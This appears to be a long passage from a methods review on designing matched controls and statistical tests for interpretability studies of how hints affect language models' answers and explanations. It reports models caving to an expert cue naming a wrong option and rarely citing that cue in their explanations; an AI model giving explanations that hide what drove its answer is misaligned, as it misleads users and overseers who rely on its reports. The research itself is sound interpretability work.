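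The gain over format-only text also isn't necessarily a gain over no text. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems without a scaffold, 58% with the format-only text and 60% with the helpful concept. The helpful concept gains two points over its control only because the control lowered the model's accuracy. He and colleagues treat their 1.22-point gain as a diagnostic comparison, not a pure measure of the effect of meaning.

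Researchers can also create an empty hint by swapping real hints between tasks. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair computer programs, defines a placebo as a control that keeps the prompt's fixed parts but either removes the relevant error information or pairs tasks with the wrong errors. Swapping keeps the vocabulary and length realistic, which a generic sentence may not. In the mathematics experiment, it would mean giving each problem the concept written for another.

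When one model revises another's draft, it may do better because it solves the problem again, even if the draft has no useful content. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) use four matched conditions to separate this effect from the effects of the prompt's form and the draft's content.

Placebo prompts are also useful when measuring a model's internal features. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how a reminder not to see false correlations changes these features. An unrelated reminder of about the same length produced smaller or inconsistent changes, so added length and generic instructions probably don't explain the whole result.

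### A cue with a known effect

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a single-author preprint on four models with one to eight billion parameters, has the most detailed set of internal controls. The sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" comes before each multiple-choice question, where X is a wrong option.

On 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. Without it, the models answered X about 22% of the time, partly because they tend to choose early options.

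These figures compare a cue with no cue, and comparing two cues would give a larger difference. Qwen3-1.7B must have chosen X about 90% of the time when the cue named it. If a cue naming another wrong option, $X'$, worked equally well, the model would choose X at most 10% of the time. Switching the letter in the cue would then change the rate by at least 80 points, and any effect of merely adding an expert's opinion would cancel out.

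However, Eftekharizadeh studies how the model later explains its answer, not where it computes that answer. The prompt continues with "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the models rarely attribute their answers to the expert (1.75% of explanations in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.43% in Llama-3.2-3B and 6.43% in Qwen3-8B). Eftekharizadeh tests whether the cue nevertheless affects the computation that produces the explanation. The same controls could be used to study the answer.

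The answer in the prompt is always X, even for questions on which the model had resisted the cue. The main comparison changes the cue from X to $X'$ and measures the probabilities for the first token of the explanation. Let these be $p$ with the original cue, $p'$ with the changed cue, and $p^*$ after an intervention with the original cue in place. The effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{\langle p^* - p,\ u \rangle}{\langle p' - p,\ u \rangle}, \qquad u = \log p' - \log p$$

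where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. An effect of 1 is as large as that of actually changing the cue. For example, suppose the explanation begins with "the" 60% of the time and "it" 40% of the time, and changing the cue reverses these figures. An intervention that lowers the probability of "the" to 58% then has an effect of 0.1.

### Components that matter for any text

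A common form of evidence is that a few of the model's components, such as attention heads, account for most of a cue's effect. But some components matter for writing any fluent sentence and would rank highly whatever the cue named. The control should therefore use other components of the same kind, from the same layers and with the same general importance.

Eftekharizadeh proposes this control but matches the components only on layer and kind. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 highest-ranked of 476 components affected the explanation 2.42 times as much as matched random components did. On a separate group of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2. The average effect was only 0.57 times its standard deviation, which was also required to be 2.

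This failure does not show that general importance explains the ranking. A ratio of 1.85 still favours the selected components, but the measurement is too noisy to rely on. To test that explanation directly, a researcher could measure each component's effect on unrelated text and choose controls with similar effects.

The measure can also miss a real pathway. In earlier work on how a different type of cue affected the answer, the top 24 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as matched random components. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence instead of one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

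Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) obtained a clearer result with layer-matched controls in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. They change the counts from 50 B and 150 C to 150 B and 50 C, and keep the template, total length and text next to the answer the same. They then measure the model's preference between two words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct.

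When all the B symbols came first, switching off one attention head in Pythia-410M removed 91% of the effect of changing the counts. Switching off random heads from the same layer removed 2% on average. The researchers also chose eight heads using symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers, and tested them on a task in ordinary language where the model had to say which of two claims had more supporting reports. Switching off these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets matched by size and layer.

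The selected heads clearly matter more than typical heads in the same layers. But they could matter for yes-or-no answers in general, so the best comparison would be with heads that matter equally on an unrelated yes-or-no task.

### Splitting the effect of a transplant

Transplanting internal values between runs, as in the experiments with filler tokens, provides a second form of evidence. If values from a run with a cue change the explanation, they may have carried the cue's message. But values from another run can also change the explanation by disturbing the model, whatever message they carry.

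Two donors can separate these possibilities. One donor run has a cue that names X, and the other has a cue that names $X'$. If their transplants have effects $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_{X'}$, the generic part $G$ and the identity-specific part $C$ are

$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

Suppose the first donor has an effect of 0.20 and the second 0.30. The generic part is 0.25 and the identity-specific part is 0.05. A researcher who tested only the second donor would report 0.30, although five sixths of that effect does not depend on which option the cue named.

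In Eftekharizadeh's first run, the two effects were 0.194 and 0.189, so almost none of either depended on the letter, although each alone looks substantial at about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. The cause was that the transplant had placed values from the cue's tokens at positions that held other parts of the prompt.

Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". In another version, the expert recommended an option that did not exist. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals where available.

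| Comparison | Generic part | Identity-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| First run, positions misaligned | 0.192 | −0.003 |
| Neutral sentence of equal length | −0.005 (−0.050 to 0.035) | −0.001 (−0.020 to 0.011) |
| Nonexistent option | −0.053 (−0.102 to −0.013) | 0.001 (−0.026 to 0.022) |

With the neutral sentence, neither part differs measurably from zero. The preprint's main text calls the generic part "clearly nonzero", but the interval in its appendix contradicts this. Only the nonexistent option produced a clear generic effect, about ten times that of the neutral sentence.

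An invalid letter is therefore a poor neutral control, even though it has the same form as a valid one, because the model may respond to the strangeness of recommending a missing option. Wording matters too, since a paraphrase of the cue that named the same option changed the measurement by about 4.5 times the smallest effect the test was designed to detect.

These results come from 40 questions and one model. They make a large identity-specific effect at the transplanted components unlikely, but they don't rule out one up to about 2% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

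### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third form of evidence is that the cue's letter can be decoded from the model's vectors. Eftekharizadeh takes the vector at the last token before the answer, once with each cue, and subtracts one from the other. The question is the same in both runs, so most of its contribution cancels. If the cue changes from A to B, the difference is

$$h_i^{B} - h_i^{A} = (b_B - b_A) + e_i$$

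Here $h_i^{A}$ and $h_i^{B}$ are the vectors for question $i$ with the two cues, $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the average contributions of the two letters, and $e_i$ is the part of the difference that the letters do not explain. Eftekharizadeh estimated the letters' contributions from some questions and used them to predict the differences for others. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97 in the three models, so the letters accounted for about 95% of the squared size of the differences.

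To test whether the explanation uses this information, Eftekharizadeh removed it. If $v$ is the direction from one letter's contribution to the other's, scaled to length one, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v \rangle v$$

A second edit replaced the component along $v$ with its value from the run with the other cue.

Two controls used the same edits. One used a random direction that reflected the usual variation in the model's vectors. The other repeated the fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so a change of cue from A to C might be labeled as a change from D to B. Each control was run with three random seeds.

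The strongest result came from removing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B, where the $R^2$ was 0.95.

| Direction removed | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue (the same for every seed) | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Scrambled labels | 0.0018 | 0.0022 | 0.0017 |
| Random | −0.0010 | −0.0003 | −0.0007 |

The cue direction had a clearly larger effect than the random direction with all three seeds, but the directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The random control alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the explanation depends on the cue's letter.

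Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the result would pass only if the upper limit of the 95% interval for this share was below 50%, and it wasn't. The cue direction still had a measurably larger effect than the scrambled one with two of the three seeds, so the failure doesn't mean that the two directions are equivalent. The whole effect is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue.

The scrambled control may be stricter than it looks, because removing the scrambled direction could remove some information about which option the cue named. Scrambling changes the labels but not the vectors, each of which is a real difference between two cue letters. Any direction fitted to these vectors is a weighted sum of them. If letters account for 95% of the differences, they should account for roughly the same share of the scrambled direction, although it will usually point towards the wrong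 letters.

This would be another case of over-matching, because the 61% to 76% may include a real effect of the cue's letter. A direction fitted to an irrelevant detail, such as which of seven professions the expert has, would avoid this problem.

Scrambling also changed which pairs of letters occurred together, and the scrambled data had three to four times as many distinct pairs as the original. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses a more careful method for training data in which each prompt offers a choice of two words. Besides a plain shuffle, it includes a control that reassigns the chosen words among prompts. Each word keeps its total count and goes only to prompts that offered it, and half of the choices must differ from the originals. A similar rule for cue letters could preserve how often each pair occurs.

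### Edits of unequal size

Two directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes. For the vector $(5, 1)$, removing the component along the first axis changes the vector by 5, while removing the component along the second changes it by 1. The first edit may have a larger effect only because it is larger.

Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of each edit. In the Llama-3.2-3B result, the median edits with scrambled labels were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those with the cue direction, so size does not explain why the scrambled labels reproduced so much of the effect. Edits with the random direction were about 1.9 times as large as those with the cue direction and still had no similar effect.

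The other two main models gave little to interpret. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither removing nor replacing the cue component had a measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing it had a detectable effect, about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue, but the controls again received edits of different sizes.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, produced the only result that met the preset rules. The cue changed its answers less often, raising the rate of answering X by 29.7 points. Replacing the cue component had an effect of 0.00047 (95% interval 0.00020 to 0.00075). Across all three seeds, scrambled labels reproduced only 16% to 23% of this effect, and random directions reproduced 1% to 4%.

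The edits were badly matched in size. Edits to the cue direction were about three times as large as those to the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those to the random ones. If the effect were proportional to edit size, matching the sizes would raise the share reproduced by scrambled labels to roughly 40% to 65%, which could change the conclusion. The relationship may not be proportional, so these figures are only a rough guide.

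The imbalance follows from the method. Replacement changes the vector by the difference between the two runs along the chosen direction, and Eftekharizadeh fitted the cue direction to capture that difference. Most other directions will capture less of it, so their edits will be smaller. Removing a component does not have this built-in imbalance, and the edits in Llama-3.2-1B were about equal in size in that test. The removal effect was indistinguishable from zero, although it had appeared positive on a smaller, earlier set of questions.

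Researchers can also match the size of the edits beforehand. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal vector into separate features. They removed the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. This lowered the probability of the answer much more than a control edit of the same overall size, which removed other features and had almost no effect.

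The size of the edit therefore cannot explain their result. But the shared features may include some that are active before almost any answer, and these would matter even if the particular reasoning did not. A further control would be to remove the features shared with the reasoning for another question that has a different answer. If this had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to the reasoning under test.

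### When one change alters two things

The comparison between X and $X'$ has another weakness, which also affects the pass in Llama-3.2-1B. The answer in the prompt is always X. If that answer is C, changing the cue from C to D also makes the expert disagree with the answer. The first word of the explanation might change because of that disagreement, regardless of which letter the expert named.

A researcher could separate these effects by keeping the correct option as the answer and comparing cues for two wrong options, so that both cues disagree with the answer. But the model would then be explaining an answer that neither cue had encouraged. This problem does not arise when the researcher studies the answer itself and leaves it free to change.

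Other carefully controlled prompts have similar problems. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares conversations that state false claims as fact with conversations that quote the claims as unverified. The quoted version changes the meaning of the earlier text but also adds a warning, so the study does not attribute the difference to either change alone.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, changing the number of B and C symbols also changes their positions. When they kept the counts equal and changed only the order, the model's preference moved by 0.32 to 1.85 logits. Changing the counts moved it by 0.24 to 3.18 logits, depending on the order. Position alone can therefore affect the preference as much as some changes in the counts do, even in prompts of identical length.

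### Why a failed control does not show absence

If a control fails, the claim is not established for the place and method tested. Eftekharizadeh concludes this and does not claim that the explanations do not depend on the cue. The explanations could depend on information from another position or direction, or on information that several positions store together.

The tests of directions are especially limited because they edit only one position, in an early layer. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue's letter was easiest to decode, but the model may use the letter in a different layer. The cue sentence also remains in the prompt, and the explanation's tokens can attend to it directly, so the edit could have almost no effect even if the explanation depends heavily on the cue.

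There is some evidence that the explanation does respond to the cue sentence. Changing the cue's letter while keeping the answer fixed changed the probabilities for the first token by 0.074 nats, a unit for the difference between two distributions. With only two possible words, lowering the probability of one from 60% to about 41% would be a change of this size. The explanation could be responding to the expert's disagreement with the answer, and changing any letter in a prompt may have some effect. Still, the failed tests do not rule out every influence of the cue.

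The written explanations are also inconclusive. In the three main models, the edits left between 97% and nearly 100% of them unchanged. A much larger edit did change the text, which confirms that the intervention worked, but the smaller edits may still have been too weak to reveal an effect.

A more useful check would apply the same edit before the model chooses its answer, because the cue is known to affect that choice. If replacing the component for X with the one for $X'$ made the model choose $X'$ more often, that would show that the test can detect at least one real use of the cue. If the answer did not change, the failure on the explanation would be much less informative.

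## Building a matched control and testing the difference

To test whether an answer came from a hint, a researcher can follow seven steps: state the claim and the output, fix the regions, choose a control region, match its tokens, report what remains unmatched, test the difference, and confirm it with an intervention. The order matters because most steps involve choices that can change the result, and someone who has already seen the scores can easily come to favour choices that support the claim.

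### Stating the claim and fixing the regions

The claim has to name an output, such as the log-probability of option C at the point where the reasoning first commits to an answer. The difference between two options is often a better output than one option alone. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models develop during training, scores each prompt by the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. In a hint experiment, the output could be the logit of C minus the logit of D. If the word "answer" contributes +2 to both logits, it contributes zero to the difference. This removes some generic attribution before the researcher chooses a control region, although a line break that contributes 2.0 to C and 1.5 to D still contributes 0.5 to the difference.

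The researcher should then define the regions by a rule that a program can apply without access to the scores. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses such rules in an experiment that replaces internal values at the question and at filler positions. The question region includes every token that overlaps the text between two fixed phrases. For a Gemma model, filler means line breaks and indentation in the response. For a DeepSeek model, it means the prompt's last line break and any response tokens made up of punctuation or line breaks. The two filler rules select different kinds of token, so a difference between the two models' filler effects could come from the rules.

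The text included in the total also needs to be fixed. In the example from Achara and colleagues, with ordinary training questions as the baseline, the eight-token clue held 2.07% of the mass in the full text but 22.97% in the case description. Runs of eight other tokens in the case description averaged more, at 26.37%.

Tokenizers can make a planned boundary impossible. Gupta and colleagues note that some tokenizers merge a bracket and a letter into one token, such as "(B". This token is both generic and identity-bearing, so the researcher has to change the hint's punctuation or put such tokens in a separate group. The region may also be missing from some prompts, so it is worth checking for. Gupta and colleagues found that preprocessing had left the versions with and without the cue identical in 24% of the prompts that should have contained a suggested answer. They excluded these prompts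 from their measures of caving.

### Three sources of control region

The control region can be another sentence in the same prompt, the text at the same position in another prompt, or the same sentence with different content. The table shows which properties each choice holds fixed.

| Control region | Length | Position | Format | Token identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sentence in the same prompt | Yes, if written to length | No, but alternating the order balances it | Yes, if written to the same pattern | Only for words the sentences share |
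| Same position in another prompt | Yes, if cut to length | Yes, if the prompts are equally long | Only if the prompts share a template | No |
| Same sentence, changed content | Yes, if the new words have as many tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the changed words |

If the control is another sentence in the same prompt, one run of the model produces both scores, and they are shares of the same total. For the hint "The student picked option C", the control could be "The student entered room C", which has the same form and repeats the letter but doesn't suggest an answer.

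The two sentences can't occupy the same position, so the researcher should put the hint first in half of the prompts and the control first in the other half. Suppose the hint's message multiplies its mass by $r$, and the earlier position multiplies the mass of either sentence by $k$. The ratio of hint to control is $rk$ when the hint comes first and $r/k$ when it comes second. The geometric mean of the two ratios is

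$$\sqrt{rk \cdot \frac{r}{k}} = r$$

With $r = 1.2$ and $k = 1.5$, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.8. Their geometric mean is 1.2, which equals $r$, while their ordinary average is 1.3. This is a good reason to average matched enrichment geometrically.

Taking the control from the same position in another input has a precedent in research on eye movements. People tend to look at the centre of a photograph whatever it shows, so a model can predict their gaze fairly well without using the photograph's content. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) measured how well maps separate the places where people looked from other places. When the other places came from the whole image, a map that highlighted only the centre had an AUROC of 0.78, almost as high as the 0.80 for a map of one other person's gaze. When they were places where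 people had looked in other images, the centre map's AUROC fell to 0.51, close to chance, and the gaze map's fell to 0.64.

This correction can be too strong because it also penalises a map for highlighting the centre when people did look there. The control text should therefore come from prompts without hints, as with the correction for usual attention at each position.

If the prompts differ in length, the same token number can be near the end of one prompt and in the middle of another. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) faced this problem when comparing whitespace tokens in mathematics solutions and Wikipedia articles. Grouping tokens by quarter of the text still left differences in position, so the study used tenths and reweighted the mathematics tokens to match the positions in Wikipedia. For a hint, if $\bar m_b$ is the average mass of control tokens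 in tenth $b$ and $h_b$ is the share of hint tokens there, the adjusted control average is

$$\bar m_{\text{adj}} = \sum_b h_b\, \bar m_b$$

For a simple example, suppose positions are divided into halves instead of tenths, and a line break in the control prompts receives on average 0.4% of the mass in the first half and 0.1% in the second. If 80% of these line breaks are in the first half, their overall average is 0.34%. But if only half of the line breaks in hints are in the first half, the fair comparison is with 0.25%. The study also checked distance from the final answer, which makes sense because two tokens at the same relative position can be at different distances from the answer.

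A hint with changed content is a close match only if the token count stays the same. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, compares each prompt about a real drug with three versions altered with made-up wording. It keeps a set only if all four versions have the same number of tokens and the fully altered version lowers the measured probability by more than 0.1, which left 168 sets. Equal token counts keep the positions aligned. Requiring a drop in probability ensures that there is an effect to locate, but it also makes the average effect in these sets larger than in prompts generally.

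A hint that names a different option can be misleading as a control for attribution mass. Suppose a hint that names C makes the model choose C, and a hint that names D makes it choose D. Each hint may hold 15% of the mass for the answer the model gives, which would make matched enrichment 1.0 even though the hint decides the answer. To compare mass, the researcher should use a control that doesn't hint at an answer, such as the sentence about room C. A hint that names another option is better for testing whether the answer changes.

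A changed hint can lower accuracy by itself, like the format-only text in the mathematics experiment. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), a study of hints about images, therefore compares both correct hints and hints with swapped roles against a baseline with no hint.

A control must also be free of the effect being tested. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between two checkpoints, which moved 61% to 73% of the difference in how susceptible the checkpoints were to cues. In Tulu, some of the control sets of six random layers moved 63% to 74%, so the result failed the rule they had set in advance. They noticed that these sets included a layer containing one of the most important heads. New random sets that avoided the relevant layers all moved less than 30%. Excluding that layer is reasonable, but the second comparison is less convincing than if it had been the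 first, because they reused the same questions after seeing the failure. A control sentence could have the same flaw if it stated a fact that supported option C.

### Matching the tokens

A control of the right length can still contain the wrong mix of tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that commas, articles and line breaks at least 65 tokens back receive about a sixth of the attention that does not go to sinks, and concludes that the model gets no information from them. A hint with ten commas could therefore receive more attention than a control with five, for reasons unrelated to the hint's message.

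*Learning to Read Out* provides a more thorough way to match tokens. For every token in its vocabulary, a model has a vector that it uses to calculate the token's logit. He and colleagues trained probes to tell from this vector whether a token belongs to a category of words, such as animals. Since words in a category may also be similar in frequency or length, the probes could succeed without detecting any meaning. To check this, the researchers sorted tokens into bins by frequency, number of characters, vector length, whether the token starts with a space, and token class (such as lowercase word, digit or punctuation). They then used three controls:

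- a probe that received only these properties and not the vector
- a probe for random tokens from the same bins as the category's tokens
- a probe trained after shuffling the category labels within each bin

In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy across 35 categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. By step 1,000 of 143,000, accuracy in every category exceeded the 95th percentile of both the random-token and shuffled-label controls.

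The bins carry over to attribution. If a hint has $n_b$ tokens in bin $b$, and other tokens in that bin have an average mass of $\bar m_b$, the mass we would expect from the types of token alone is

$$M_{\text{expected}} = \sum_b n_b\, \bar m_b$$

For example, a hint might have 12 punctuation marks, 7 common words and 1 capital letter. If such tokens elsewhere average 0.8%, 0.1% and 1.7% of the mass each, the expected total is 9.6 + 0.7 + 1.7 = 12%. A hint with 15% of the mass would then have a matched enrichment of 15 / 12 = 1.25.

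Other parts of the recipe need to change. Vector length should be the length of the input embedding, because gradient times input multiplies the gradient by that embedding. Position has to be added as a property, since tokens in a vocabulary don't have a position. The bins also have to be coarser. Five groups for frequency, three for word length, three for vector length, two for spacing and five for token class make 450 bins, more than the number of tokens in a 400-token prompt. He and colleagues could choose from a whole vocabulary and still had to relax the match when a bin was empty. Pooling tokens from many prompts with the same template would help fill the bins.

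Shuffling the labels of individual tokens works for a vocabulary but is a poor test for a hint, because it would compare a complete sentence with tokens scattered across the prompt. The five-prompt test below avoids this by swapping the labels of the whole hint and the whole control sentence.

Some differences will remain after matching, and researchers should report them. At a minimum, they can give each region's average token count, distance from the answer, number of punctuation marks, embedding length and surprisal. Because matching on surprisal can remove a real effect, they should report the result with and without that match. It also helps to state how large an unmatched influence would need to be to explain the result. For example, if matched enrichment is 1.10, any unmatched property that raises the hint's mass by 10% would be enough.

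### Why 20 permutations cannot give a p-value below 1/21

He and colleagues used 20 permutations for each category and type of control. The p-value of such a test is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of permutations and $k$ is the number that give a result at least as high as the observed one. If the labels carry no information, the observed result is just one more random arrangement, and each of the 21 results is equally likely to be the highest. The observed result will therefore be the highest with a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048, and the p-value cannot be lower however extreme the result is. Without the added ones, the formula could give zero, which would mean that chance could never produce such a result.

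If one permutation matches the observed result, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The 95th percentile of 20 values is between the two highest, so a category can exceed it and still have a p-value of 0.095. He and colleagues note that this threshold is slightly less strict than requiring a p-value below 0.05.

Twenty permutations are also too few to correct for multiple tests. If none of the 35 categories had a real effect, we would expect one or two to reach 0.048 by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would require at least 699 permutations. This is not a serious problem for He and colleagues' overall result, because all 35 categories passed, but it would be a serious problem if only two had passed.

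### A test on five prompts

In this invented test, the hint makes up 5% of the tokens in every prompt, and the control sentence is the same length. The masses are percentages of the total.

| Prompt | Hint | Control | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | +3 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 18 | 17 | +1 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | −1 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | +5 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
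| Average | 15 | 13.4 | +1.6 | 1.10 (geometric) |

The hints have an average raw enrichment of 15 / 5 = 3.0, but the controls have 2.7, so matched enrichment is only about 1.10.

A sign-flip test shows how likely chance alone is to produce a difference at least this large. If the hint's message has no effect and the researcher has randomised the order of the sentences, the labels "hint" and "control" are interchangeable within each prompt, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Five prompts give $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least the observed total of 8.

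The highest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 0 = 10. Making one of the 1s negative lowers it to 8, while making the 3 negative lowers it to 4. Only three combinations of signs for the nonzero differences therefore give a total of at least 8. The zero can have either sign without changing the total, which doubles the count to six. The one-sided p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19. Using the logarithms of the ratios gives the same p-value.

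The same test on the raw figures would have given a p-value of 1/32, or 0.03, because all five hints have a raw enrichment above 1 and only one of the 32 combinations is as extreme as that. This result shows only that the hints receive more mass than the average token, which is also true of the control sentences.

The matched figures are consistent with the hint having no extra mass or a substantial amount. A 95% interval based on the t-distribution runs from −1.4 to +4.6 points, or from 0.91 to 1.33 for the ratio. Because one difference is zero, the p-value could not have been lower than 2/32, or 0.06, even if the other four had all been positive. If the true difference were 1.6 points with the same spread, a researcher would need about 20 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

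### Why the prompt is the unit of resampling

If each hint has 20 tokens, the five prompts contain 100 hint tokens and 100 control tokens. Testing the two groups against each other would usually give a much smaller p-value, but the tokens are not independent. Tokens in the same hint share a question, an answer and a sentence, so whatever raises one token's score may raise the others.

If the scores of two tokens in the same hint have a correlation of $\rho$, and each hint has $m$ tokens, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

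$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 tokens and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The 100 tokens then give only as much information as 21 independent ones, and treating them all as independent makes the standard error less than half as large as it should be. More fundamentally, a claim about how the model treats hints has to hold for new prompts, and longer hints add tokens without showing how much the result varies between prompts.

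The prompts may not be independent either. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question made a Llama base model cave on 46% of 41 items, compared with none when the same text had no chat roles. But the 41 items came from only 11 questions. The p-value was 0.000004 when items were treated as independent and 0.002 when questions were the units. For a Gemma model, it rose from 0.016 to 0.03. Both effects remain statistically significant, but the evidence for the Llama effect is much weaker when questions are the units.

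He and colleagues found a similar problem with related words. In their first analysis, 37% of the test tokens from the categories had another form of the same word in the training data, such as "dog" and "Dog". When they kept all forms of a word together, median accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841. Accuracy for one category, which had 24 tokens from 14 words, fell to chance.

A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, should keep such groups together. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) draws whole questions with all their answers, so every answer given with a cue stays paired with the answer given without it. Its intervals do not include variation between repeated runs of the models. In the five-prompt example, each bootstrap sample would consist of five prompts drawn with replacement, each with both of its masses. If all the prompts use the same hint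 sentence, the interval applies only to that wording.

### Confirming the difference with an intervention

A researcher who finds a reliable difference in mass should use it to predict the model's behaviour. The simplest way to test the prediction is to mask the hint and the control sentence separately in the same prompts and compare how far the chosen output falls. The researcher can apply the sign-flip test to these differences too. They can then change the hint's letter and let the model answer again to see whether the answer depends on the option that the hint names.

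Claims about where the model stores the message require activation patching, and the choice of position affects what a patch can show. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses prompts that define a word in a way that conflicts with its usual meaning, along with neutral prompts of the same length. It measures the preference $m$ for the defined meaning over a competing one, and calculates how much of the preference a patch restores:

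$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{conflict}}}{m_{\text{neutral}} - m_{\text{conflict}}}$$

The defined word differs between the two prompts, so patching its position in an early layer is almost the same as editing the text. The token that gives the new meaning is identical in both, so a patch there transfers only information that came from the token's context. The study also replaced the value at this position with one from another item to test whether the match mattered.

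The same distinction applies to hints. Patching the letter C in an early layer is mostly equivalent to changing the letter in the text, whereas patching the line break after the hint tests whether the model has stored the hint's message there.

Researchers should decide in advance what counts as success. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) transplants values from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly. To pass, the transplant has to shift the model's preference by more than 1 nat in a prompt where the constraint applies, and by no more than 1 nat in a prompt without it. This is better than testing one condition alone, but effects of 1.1 and 0.9 nats would pass even though they are nearly equal. Testing the difference between the two conditions would avoid this.

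### Which control suffices for which claim

The table gives the least demanding control that would support each claim, assuming that the researcher tests it across enough independent prompts.

| Claim | Sufficient control |
|---|---|
| The hint has more mass than the average token | None, since raw enrichment measures this |
| The hint has more mass than similar text | A matched sentence in the same prompt, with the order balanced |
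| The extra mass is due to the hint's message | A version of the hint without the message, with the same types of token and similar surprisal |
| The answer depends on which option the hint names | The same hint with another option, and a new answer |
| The hint's mass explains why the model followed it | Runs in which the model resisted the same hint |
| The hint affects the answer more than a passage of the reasoning does | Replacement of each in turn, with all later text regenerated |
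| The model stores the hint's message at a line break | A patch from a run whose hint names another option, compared with the same patch at similar line breaks |
| Certain attention heads carry the hint's message | Heads from the same layers that matter equally for unrelated text |

### Hint studies that meet some of the conditions

Five searches of arXiv, a preprint archive, for papers since mid-2025 found no hint study that meets all the conditions in the procedure. Such a study may exist, because the search was small and did not include the wider web.

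In *H2R*, Tu and colleagues compare regions directly but without a matched control region. As the hints became more informative, the share of attention on the problem's context fell from 0.65 to 0.25, and the share on the final sub-question from 0.34 to 0.07. They conclude that the model integrates the hints into its reasoning. They also report that a hint about one sub-question draws attention only to the parts of the prompt for that hint, and they treat this as evidence of selective attention. But the prompt contains no other hints in that condition, so this would happen even if the model attended to all text equally.

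Other studies test the effect of hints without comparing regions of the text. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* and *Beyond Correct Answers* measure how different cues change the model's answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) regenerates the reasoning from different points to measure how the sentences a hint encourages affect the final answer. Zaman and Srivastava find that tokens related to the hint often become decodable inside the model near the word "answer" or after words such as "however". Counting how often the other options become decodable at the same words would show how much of this pattern is specific to the hint.

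Gupta and colleagues come closest. They define the output precisely, measure attention to the cued letter in prompts without a cue, compare the chosen heads with random ones, and base their causal claims on interventions. They do not use a control sentence of the same form as the cue, and they acknowledge that their item-level tests do not account for several items sharing a question. Adding a sentence such as "The student entered room C" to the prompts without a cue, and treating each question as one unit, would address both problems.
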